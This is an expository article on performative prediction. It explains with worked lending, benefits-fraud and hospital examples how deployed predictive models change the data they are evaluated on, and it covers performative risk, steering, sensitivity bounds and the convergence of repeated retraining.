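# Evaluating deployed predictors whose predictions change the behavior they predict

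## Offline evaluation and the ways a prediction changes its outcome

Banks, welfare agencies, hospitals and schools use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a particular borrower is to default or a particular claim is to turn out fraudulent. The bank then uses the estimate to set an interest rate, or the agency uses it to decide whom to investigate, and that action can change the event the model estimated. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term now used for this in machine learning. A prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the data that the model has to predict.

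Economists had been arguing over the same problem since the 1920s, chiefly about forecasts of prices and business activity. In machine learning, the problem affects offline evaluation, a test of accuracy on data from before deployment that a model usually has to pass before anyone uses it.

### Testing a model on held-out records

Suppose a lender has records of 30,000 finished loans, each with the borrower's features (income, debts, payment history) and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. A flexible model can memorize the loans it trains on, including the noise, so its accuracy on those loans is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. The lender therefore trains the model on some of the loans and keeps the rest as a held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. A common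 rule of thumb, repeated in mlr-org's handbook of machine learning software, is to use two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing.

There are several ways to score the predictions. A loss is a penalty for a single prediction. Squared loss, for example, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Suppose the model gave four borrowers default probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the borrowers at 0.8 and 0.2 defaulted. Their losses are 0.04, 0.09, 0.64 and 0.01, which average 0.195. Average loss is also called risk.

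AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a defaulter) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The four borrowers make four such pairs, and the model orders three of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving all four predictions would leave the AUC unchanged but would change the model's calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives borrowers a 20 percent chance of default, about 20 in 100 of them default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats calibration as the basic condition that any probability forecast has to meet.

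All of these figures describe old loans. To read them as figures about next year's loans, the lender has to assume that next year's borrowers will resemble the old ones, and that they will do so whichever model the lender picks. People seldom state the second half of that assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, show where it sits in the mathematics. The standard definition of risk is

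Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over cases z drawn from D,

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss, z for one person's features and outcome, and D for the distribution that generates such people. D has no θ in it. Changing the model changes the predictions and nothing else. Performative prediction drops this one restriction and writes D(θ), the distribution map, which gives the data that each model's deployment would produce.

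The restriction also fails outside scoring. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that chatbot users change their prompts when the model changes, so the model that does better on a stored pool of prompts may do worse in a live trial.

### Five channels from the score to the data

A score in use can alter the data by at least five routes. Each has an ordinary illustration in lending and another in benefits.

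| Channel | Credit | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes the outcome | A high risk score brings a high interest rate, and the dearer loan is harder to repay. | A high fraud score brings an early call from a caseworker, the claimant corrects an income figure, and the overpayment never happens. |
| People change their recorded features | Applicants pay down a credit card just before applying, because card balances count. | Claimants hear that frequent changes of address raise the score and stop reporting moves. |
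| Different people apply | Safe borrowers whom the new score overprices go to a competitor. | Eligible people who fear an investigation never claim. |
| The institution learns outcomes for different people | The lender sees repayment or default only from applicants it approved. | The agency establishes fraud, or its absence, only where it investigates. |
| Staff change how they work | Loan officers stop phoning employers when the score looks good. | Investigators dig longer in high-scoring files and so find more. |

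A prediction can make its own outcome more or less likely through the first channel. The interest-rate case, which is the opening example in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), is self-fulfilling because the forecast of default helps to cause the default. The caseworker's phone call is self-negating, as is the hospital follow-up described in the same paper, where a high predicted risk of readmission triggers the care that prevents readmission. In self-negating cases, the model will look wrong afterwards because someone used its prediction to prevent the outcome.

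Some channels are also harder to deal with than others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) suggests that a bank could perhaps handle the price effect by predicting default at a given interest rate, since the bank knows what rate it charged. The paper describes applicants' own adjustments as harder to fix. An applicant who pays down a credit card for one month looks like the thrifty borrowers in the old data without having become thrifty, so the correlation the model learned no longer holds.

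Predictions can change the recorded data without changing anyone's behavior when labels are selective, meaning that the institution sees outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. The same people can default at the same rate as before while the lender's file fills up with a different sample of them. Staff can have a similar effect. If investigators spend three days on a high-scoring claim and an hour on a low-scoring one, recorded fraud will rise with the score even where actual fraud does not, and the model will do better on its next test as a result. Fybish and Susnjak repeat a list of feedback loops from earlier work by Pagan and colleagues that covers outcomes, features, sampling and strategic behavior. The list has no separate entry for staff, though they are often the people who read the score in a welfare office or a bank branch.

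### Outside drift and Goodhart's law

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A recession raises defaults no matter which score the lender uses, or whether it uses one at all. Fybish and Susnjak call such changes exogenous and the model-caused ones endogenous. The distinction depends on whether the change would have happened if the institution had deployed a different model. A chart of the error rate over time cannot show this counterfactual. If a lender launches a new score in March and a recession starts in April, both may have contributed to the rise in defaults by December.

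Lenders usually respond to a recession by retraining their model on fresh data, and the new model fits if conditions then hold steady. But when the model itself caused the data to change, deploying its replacement can change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues observe that people who ignore performativity see it as unexplained distribution shift and retrain anyway.

Performativity is broader than Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes the second channel well, where people target the measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model predicts school success from the number of books at home. But performativity also includes many cases where nobody is trying to influence the prediction. In another of their examples, a navigation service predicts a quick route,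 sends thousands of drivers down it and so creates a jam. A borrower who defaults under a punishing interest rate isn't trying to influence the prediction either.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid forecasts, because any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the result. He wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, with each man guessing what the other will guess, and thought the problem got worse with more than two people.

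Two papers answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll may draw voters toward the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing one (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no influence on events, from public ones, which may. Write ŷ for the public forecast and y for the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let R be the function that turns one into the other:

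y = R(ŷ).

If R(ŷ) is the outcome that occurs when the forecast ŷ is made public, the forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. A 1954 result shows that at least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast ŷ on the horizontal axis and the outcome R(ŷ) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Outcome and forecast are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least 0 when ŷ = 0 and at most 0 when ŷ = 1, so it must equal 0 for some ŷ in [0, 1].

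Morgenstern's concern was self-defeating forecasts. Suppose that 30 percent of some class of benefit claims misstate income when nobody checks. The agency publishes a forecast ŷ of this share and checks claims in proportion to it, so the resulting share is R(ŷ) = 0.30 − 0.25ŷ. If the agency announces 30 percent, which would be correct if kept private, the checks bring the share down to 22.5 percent. Announcing 22.5 percent also fails, because the agency then checks fewer claims and the share is about 24.4 percent. But an announcement of 24 percent comes true, because 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.24.

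As an example of a self-fulfilling forecast, suppose a lender sets the interest rate for a whole town based on its forecast of the town's default rate. If the forecast is 20 percent or less, loans stay cheap and 10 percent of borrowers default. If it is 40 percent or more, loans are so expensive that 60 percent default. Between those forecasts, the default rate rises linearly. Forecasts of 10 percent and 60 percent therefore both come true. So does a forecast of about 27 percent, but it is unstable, since a forecast of 28 percent already produces a default rate of 30 percent. A lender that forecasts 60 percent could find its forecasts exactly right every year and never learn that only 10 percent of the same town's borrowers would default if loans were cheaper.

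The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the agency's announcement and checks moved claimants only half as much, R would become 0.30 − 0.125ŷ and the correct forecast would rise from 24 to about 27 percent. Existence is also not guaranteed in every setting. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

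Assuming continuity is also restrictive, because institutions often use cutoffs. A school that gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level makes the actual chance jump at that cutoff. In Perdomo's example of such a jump, an event has probability ŷ + 0.01 if the published forecast ŷ is 0.5 or less, and ŷ − 0.01 if it is more, so no single forecast matches the resulting probability. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number does match the event's frequency on average, and passes, to any desired precision, every calibration check that varies smoothly with the forecast. The forecaster achieves this by keeping the event's probability near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict, so the squared loss is about 0.25, the worst available. A forecaster who always announced 0 would be off by one percentage point, since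 the event would then happen 1 time in 100, but would have a loss of only 0.01.

A forecast can also come true without benefiting anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth, then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, those with slow-growing tumors. However, fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 70 percent survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 percent survive with treatment and 20 percent without it. After deployment,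 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients it ranked low now do even worse.

A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for a group that now survives at 20 percent. It would also have detected a change for the better if the hospital had used the same model to find the patients whom treatment helps most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result that conflicts with common practice in medicine. In their set-up, if a model is well calibrated on the historical data and stays well calibrated once doctors act on it, then it has not changed the patients' outcomes, and so was of no use for deciding whom to treat.

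## What loss on old data says about loss after deployment

Suppose a lender uses one credit score and is considering another. From its records of loans made under the current score, it can compute how well the new score would have predicted defaults. But it needs to know how accurate the new score will be once the lender uses it to set interest rates. The new score may be more or less accurate then than it was on the old loans. The difference can be expressed exactly, and an evaluator can sometimes put a limit on its size.

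### Performative risk

The distribution map D(θ) of Perdomo and colleagues depends on the decisions an institution makes with a model as well as on the model's formula. If the lender keeps its formula but starts charging high-scoring applicants more, its data will change, so θ has to cover the pricing rule too. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

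PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the map is stateless, meaning that a given model produces the same data no matter when the lender deploys it or which model came before. D(θ) therefore cannot account for recessions or for borrowers whose behavior depends on the score they received last year.

D(θ) is also the distribution after people have finished reacting to θ. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes slow from rapid deployment. Estimates of a drug's efficacy change only after another long trial, so patients and doctors have time to adapt to each one. Traffic forecasts change so often that drivers are still adapted to the last forecast when a new one arrives. Under rapid deployment, the first losses after a launch are therefore measured on data shaped by the previous model.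 A lender that checks its new score very early may be measuring little more than the offline loss.

### Learning and steering

Call the current model φ and the candidate θ. The lender's file comes from D(φ), so an offline evaluation of the candidate estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)). Adding this quantity to the performative risk and subtracting it again gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

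Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the identity a tautology, but it separates two ways a model can get a low loss. The model can predict the existing population well, which is ordinary learning and makes the first term small. It can also change the population into one on which its loss is lower, which makes the bracket negative. They call this steering. Although the word suggests intent, the bracket includes unintended changes too, and it is positive when the change raises the loss.

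Offline evaluation measures only the first term. For the current model, θ and φ are the same, so the bracket is zero and the lender can calculate that model's performative risk directly from its old data. An offline comparison of the two scores is therefore uneven, because it sets the current model's full loss against only the first term of the candidate's.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same example works as a story about loans. Each borrower has one feature, X, which is 1 for the riskier kind of borrower and −1 for the safer kind. The outcome Y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Model θ forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX. Once the lender acts on the forecast, the actual probability is

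1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the effect of the feature itself and ε is the strength with which a forecast pushes the outcome in its own direction. Let both be 0.2. Before there is any model, 70 percent of the riskier borrowers default and 30 percent of the safer ones. (Real default rates are much lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) If the lender deploys θ = 0.2, which forecasts exactly 70 and 30 percent, the riskier borrowers pay more and the safer ones less, and the default rates become 74 and 26 percent.

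The squared loss for one borrower is (Y − 1/2 − θX)². Multiplying it out gives three parts. The first, (Y − 1/2)², always equals 0.25. The second is −2θ times X(Y − 1/2), and on data that model φ produced, X(Y − 1/2) averages μ + εφ. The third is θ². So

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 0.25 − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ².

Data collected before any model was deployed correspond to φ = 0, a forecast of 50 percent for everyone. The loss on these data is 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.2. Performative risk is the loss when φ = θ, so PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

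| Model | Forecasts for the two kinds of borrower | Loss on old data | Loss once deployed, ε = 0.2 | Loss once deployed, ε = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.226 |
| θ = 1/3 | 83% and 17% | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.272 |

When ε = 0.2, the model with θ = 0.2 has the lowest loss on old data of any model of this form, but after deployment its loss is higher than that of the model with θ = 1/3. The steering term is −0.016 for θ = 0.2 and −0.044 for θ = 1/3, and the difference of 0.028 is larger than the offline gap of 0.018. For these two models, the ranking reverses whenever ε is above 0.125.

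The model with the lower performative risk, θ = 1/3, has the less accurate probabilities. It forecasts 83 percent for borrowers who then default at a rate of 77 percent, while θ = 0.2 forecasts 70 percent for borrowers who default at a rate of 74 percent. Tsoy and colleagues explain such cases by splitting squared loss into the squared error of the forecast probability and the uncertainty of the outcome. These parts are 0.002 and 0.192 for θ = 0.2, and 0.004 and 0.179 for θ = 1/3. The total is lower for θ = 1/3 because its high interest rates make the riskier borrowers default more reliably and its low rates make the safer borrowers repay more reliably. Tsoy and colleagues find a similar effect in their set-up. When outcomes follow forecasts, minimizing performative risk favors exaggerated forecasts that push the average outcome toward an extreme. A low performative risk means that the lender's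 predictions have low loss, but here the lender achieves it partly by making riskier borrowers default more often.

A negative ε fits benefit fraud better, since a high score triggers a check, which prevents the overpayment. With ε = −0.2, θ = 0.2 has a deployed loss of 0.226, worse than its 0.210 on old data, and θ = 1/3 does much worse still. The old data are the same for both values of ε, because nobody had acted on a forecast when they were collected. An evaluator who has only those data can't tell which column of the table applies, and the best model differs between the two columns.

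Collecting more old records doesn't help. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove a general version of this for yes-or-no predictions in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*. If the evaluator knows exactly how each prediction changes the chance of the outcome, old data are enough for an unbiased estimate of performative risk. Suppose instead that the evaluator knows the constants of that response only to within ranges whose widths add up to w. Then, for any number of old records and any learning method, there is a case in which the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the best available by w/4 or more at least half the time.

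### A limit on steering

An evaluator who doesn't know the response may still be able to limit it. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If we think of each distribution as a pile of earth, where each grain is a person and its position gives that person's features and outcome, then W is the least average distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other.

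To get from there to the loss, pair each person in D(θ) with a person in D(φ) according to the cheapest way of moving the earth. The average distance within pairs is then W. Let L be a limit on how much the loss can change per unit of change in a person's data. Within each pair, the losses of model θ differ by at most L times the distance, so the two averages differ by at most L × W. That difference is the steering term, and therefore

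|PR(θ) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ L·ε·‖θ − φ‖.

In the loan example, switching one borrower's outcome changes the squared loss by 2θ, so L = 2θ, and the sensitivity of the map is |ε|. For θ = 0.2, an evaluator who knows only that ε lies between −0.2 and 0.2 gets a margin of 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016 and can report a deployed loss between 0.194 and 0.226. These endpoints match the two values in the table, so the bound can't be any tighter. For θ = 1/3, the range is 0.183 to 0.272. The ranges overlap, and the evaluator still can't tell which model is better.

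The margin shrinks as the candidate gets closer to the current model, so an evaluator can test small changes offline. Suppose the lender now uses θ = 0.1, with a deployed loss of 0.216, and considers 0.12. The candidate's offline loss is 0.2116 and the margin is about 0.001, so the change lowers deployed loss even in the worst case.

But a small change also brings only a small offline gain, so small steps limit the harm a change can do without guaranteeing an improvement. If the lender raises θ from 0.2 to 0.22, the offline loss falls by 0.0012, from 0.194 to 0.1928. The margin is 0.0018, so the deployed loss might rise. Smaller steps don't help, because the margin exceeds the offline gain for every step upward from 0.2. Raising θ from 0.2 to any value up to 1/3 would in fact lower the deployed loss, but no offline test with this margin could confirm it.

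### Ruling out models nobody has deployed

Most institutions have used more than one model. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) combine the data from all of them. After each deployment, the evaluator has a sample of people and can compute any model's loss on it, including models never deployed. Each past deployment φ therefore gives a range for a candidate's performative risk, Risk(θ, D(φ)) plus or minus L·ε·‖θ − φ‖. The true risk must lie in all of these ranges, so the evaluator keeps the highest of the lower ends and the lowest of the upper ends. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the results performative confidence bounds. The evaluator can discard any candidate whose lower bound is above another model's upper bound, because that candidate can't be the best.

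In the loan example with ε = 0.2, suppose the evaluator knows that |ε| is at most 0.2. The lender has data from before any model was used and from a period with θ = 0.2. A model with θ = 0.5 would forecast certain default for one kind of borrower and certain repayment for the other. Its performative risk is between 0.20 and 0.40 according to the older data, and between 0.20 and 0.32 according to the newer data. Both ranges lie above 0.194, the loss the lender has already observed with θ = 0.2, so the lender can rule out θ = 0.5 without trying it. The same calculation rules out every model with θ below 0.2 or above about 0.47. The remaining models include the best one, θ = 1/3.

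This works because the evaluator sees whole cases. Someone who saw only the average loss of each deployed model would also have to allow for the direct effect of θ on the predictions, so the margins would be wider. If people don't react at all, ε is 0 and data from a single deployment determine the performative risk of every model, apart from sampling error.

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm that repeatedly deploys models from the part of the range it hasn't eliminated, and they prove that it approaches the lowest performative risk. Their bound on the remaining excess loss shrinks with the number of deployments T roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is a measure of the problem's dimension that can be as large as the number of parameters. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many deployments when d is 1 and about 4,000 times as many when d is 10. Those extra deployments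 would take many years for a bank that changes its score once a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a new deployment often costs far more than collecting data.

### Where the bound fails

The main difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know ε. It is an upper limit, over all pairs of models, on the shift in the data divided by the distance between the models. Two deployments reveal this ratio for only one pair, which gives a lower bound on ε, but deploying a third model could reveal a much larger ratio. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) offers search procedures that don't need ε as an input, though their guarantees still depend on its true value.

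Accept/reject cutoffs can make ε very large. Suppose 10,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender rejects everyone above 0.20. A new version that raises every score by 0.002 changes the decision for about 20 of them. But many scorecards add up a few whole-number points, so hundreds of applicants share a score. If 800 of them sit at 0.199, the same revision rejects all 800, and their finances change in whatever way rejection causes. If those 800 scores were exactly 0.20, any increase, however small, would have the same effect, and no finite ε would be valid.

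A cutoff alone doesn't have to cause this. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated credit applicants who lower their risk score by 0.3 whenever the reduced score would earn them automatic approval. Each applicant lowers the score by the full 0.3 or not at all, but the applicants' scores varied enough that the overall distribution of losses moved gradually with the cutoff. The researchers could check this because they had specified how applicants respond.

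Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to how differently people will behave. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the coefficient on income grows a thousandfold but the predictions stay the same. Comparing predictions avoids this problem, but models with similar predictions on old data can still provoke different reactions. If one model relies on income and the other on the number of credit cards, the second may provoke a much larger reaction, because applicants can close a card more easily than they can raise their income. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity through differences in prediction error, which an evaluator can compute for any type of data. However, the evaluator still has to deploy a model to compute its error on the data it induces.

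The number of people a new model would affect is sometimes easier to estimate than ε. A caseworker, for example, may have some idea of how many claimants a new score would affect, but is unlikely to know ε. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that their argument also works with a different measure of distance between distributions, provided that the loss is bounded. In the simplest case, if every loss is between 0 and 1 and the new model would change the data of at most 3 people in 100, the average loss can't change by more than 0.03.

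None of this helps much with a first deployment. Before an agency has a score, caseworkers use their judgment to choose whom to investigate, and their choices have shaped the old data too. Their judgment has no list of parameters φ, so ‖θ − φ‖ is undefined. The loan example avoided the problem by assuming that having no model is the same as forecasting 50 percent for everyone.

### Recent methods for measuring the response

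A confidence interval for performative risk is simple to compute for a model already in use. The institution averages the loss over a random sample of current cases and adds the usual margin for sampling error. With θ = 0.2 deployed, ε = 0.2 and 2,000 loans, the 95 percent margin is about 0.008, small enough to distinguish the deployed loss of 0.194 from the offline loss of 0.210. The institution needs outcomes for everyone in the sample, but it doesn't need to know ε. An interval is harder to compute for a model that isn't in use yet.

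Li and colleagues come closest to one. Their method adjusts only a cutoff, starting with no automatic approvals and loosening it step by step. Before each step, it adds up three numbers: the new cutoff's loss on data from the previous one, a margin for sampling error, and a margin for the response, which is a constant τ times the size of the step. The lender takes the step only if the total stays under a limit chosen beforehand. If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, then with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, the deployed loss stays under the limit at every step. With 2,000 loans per step and an allowance for 100 steps, a standard inequality gives a sampling margin of about 0.044. If τ is 1.4, loosening the cutoff by 0.05 adds another 0.07, so the response can easily add more uncertainty than sampling does. The lender must also choose τ by judgment. Li and colleagues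 say that the sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough value. In their simulation, where the sensitivity was at most 1.38, some values of τ below that also kept the final loss within the limit, but a lender couldn't count on that.

Another approach is to measure the response directly, before deploying any model. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random and comparing the groups' outcomes. In the loan example, a lender could assign each borrower a forecast of 70 or 30 percent by lottery and price the loans accordingly. If the two kinds of borrower are equally common, 54 percent of borrowers given the higher forecast would default, compared with 46 percent of those given the lower one. Dividing this 8-point difference by the 40-point difference between the forecasts gives both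 the size and the sign of ε, which here is +0.2.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases such a test needs. With outcome rates a and b in the two groups, and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number per group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

This number is about 300 for 54 and 46 percent, and about 7,200 for default rates of 11 and 10 percent. These are minimums because the formula sets the expected test result exactly at the significance threshold. At that size, the test would miss a real effect about half the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time takes roughly twice as many people. The method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone alike. If a high forecast made half the borrowers default more and the other half less, the averages could match and the test would detect no effect.

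In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) use a trial on part of the population to estimate the share of people who react. They illustrate their bounds with German records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, of whom 1,816, or 3 percent, had at least one changed feature after 14 days. For a model refitted on the changed data, they calculate with 95 percent confidence that its loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. The loss is logistic, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 50 percent for everyone scores 0.69, so a margin of 0.3 is wide. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of the margin, and the rest comes from the 3 percent of people whose features changed.

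People's records also change in the two weeks after a job loss when no model is in use. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. They give separate bounds for when the whole population reacts after a rollout. The worst case is that a trial group fulfills the predictions and the wider population defies them. They recommend deploying the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the changed samples to estimate how large the reaction will be.

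Two other recent papers give confidence intervals for a model's parameters, not its loss. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, give intervals for the parameters of the model with the lowest performative risk, but they must first fit a model of the distribution map. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, give intervals for models that an institution retrains on data its earlier models produced. They show that intervals can be much too narrow if they ignore errors carried over from earlier rounds. To correct for this, they vary the deployed parameters slightly and estimate how the data change. This gives the slope of the distribution map near the models in use, whereas ε has to hold for every pair of models the institution might consider.

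## Retraining and performative stability

A lender that deploys a new score usually refits it soon afterward on the loans made under it. Each refitted score can change the data again, so retraining may not settle on one model, and even if it does, that model may not be a good one.

### Repeated risk minimization

Perdomo and colleagues study an idealized form of retraining called repeated risk minimization. The institution deploys a model θ₀ and waits for the data D(θ₀). It finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys it as θ₁, waits for D(θ₁), and continues in the same way:

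θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

In the idealized case, every file is large enough for sampling error to vanish. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produced returns the same model, which means that no candidate has a lower loss on that data. A model is performatively optimal if no candidate has a lower performative risk. The institution can test for stability by comparing all candidates on one file, but to test for optimality it would have to evaluate each candidate on the file that candidate would produce if deployed.

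In the loan example from the previous section, with μ = ε = 0.2, the best fit to data from model φ is θ = μ + εφ. A lender that starts without a model (φ = 0) and retrains repeatedly therefore gets 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable model, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. This model forecasts default rates of 75 and 25 percent for the two kinds of borrower, and the actual rates match. Its deployed loss is 0.1875, lower than the first model's 0.194. The optimal model, μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, has a still lower loss of 0.183.

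Suppose the lender already uses the optimal model, whose forecasts are more extreme than the default rates that follow. The best fit to the lender's data is θ = 0.267. Its loss on that data is 0.179, compared with 0.183 for the current model, so switching looks like an improvement. But the new model's milder forecasts also influence borrowers less, and its loss once deployed is 0.186. Further retraining would raise the loss to 0.1875.

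When ε = −0.2, the case that fits benefit fraud, retraining overshoots and then corrects itself. The successive models are 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and so on, converging to 1/6. The optimal model is 1/7. Its loss is 0.2214, almost equal to the 0.2222 at 1/6, and both are below the first model's loss of 0.226.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining always converges. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2. It must also be β-smooth, which here means that changing a person's data by one unit changes the gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) by at most β. If the sensitivity ε of the distribution map is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance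 to that model by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Write G(θ) and G(φ) for the models that retraining would produce from their data.

1. On the data from φ, the average gradient at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there.
2. The data from θ are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ away in earth mover's distance. By smoothness, the average gradient at G(φ) on these data is at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
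3. By strong convexity, a point where the gradient is that small is at most βε‖θ − φ‖/γ from the minimum, which on the data from θ is G(θ).

So ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖. When the factor εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and a standard result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, then guarantees a single fixed point that the process approaches. (If the minimum lies on the edge of the allowed range, the first step needs a small change.)

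In the loan example, γ and β are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and each distance from 0.25 is indeed a fifth of the previous one: 0.25, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002. With a factor of 0.9, reducing the distance to 1 percent of its initial size would take 44 rounds, or 44 years for a bank that retrains once a year.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Their simplest example has a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, squared loss, and an outcome of 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. For instance, suppose a benefits agency checks every claim of some type if it forecasts that at least half are false, and otherwise checks none. Suppose also, unrealistically, that all claimants cheat when there are no checks and none cheat when there are. After a forecast of 0, every claim is false, so the agency retrains and forecasts 1. Then no claim is false,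 so it retrains and forecasts 0 again. The forecasts alternate forever, each with the maximum loss of 1. No stable model exists. The optimal forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25.

That example depends on a cutoff, but retraining can also alternate when the response is smooth and very weak. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. On any fixed dataset, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. A positive θ makes y positive, and retraining jumps to −1. That makes y negative, and the next retraining jumps to 1. The alternation occurs for every ε above zero. Strong convexity prevents it because a small change in the data then produces only a small change in the fitted model.

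### How far a stable model can be from the optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is again the limit on how much the loss can change per unit of change in a person's data. Let r be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γr²/2 higher than the stable model's. But when each model is deployed, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's, so the change in the data must lower the optimal model's loss by at least γr²/2. By the limit on steering from the previous section, this reduction is at most Lεr, so γr²/2 ≤ Lεr and r ≤ 2Lε/γ. In the loan example, θ can be at most 0.5, so L is 1. The bound is then 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

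The bound is useful only when it is small compared with the range of possible models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case where retraining converges to the worst model available. In a numerical version of that example, the outcome z equals 0.75θ, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and θ can be anything from −10 to 10. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 10 moves to 7.5, then 5.6, and on toward 0, the only stable model. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so the deployed loss rises from −25 to −14 to −8 and toward 0, its highest possible value. The theorem's conditions hold throughout, but the distance bound is 15 and no model is more than 10 away from 0, so the bound doesn't rule out any model.

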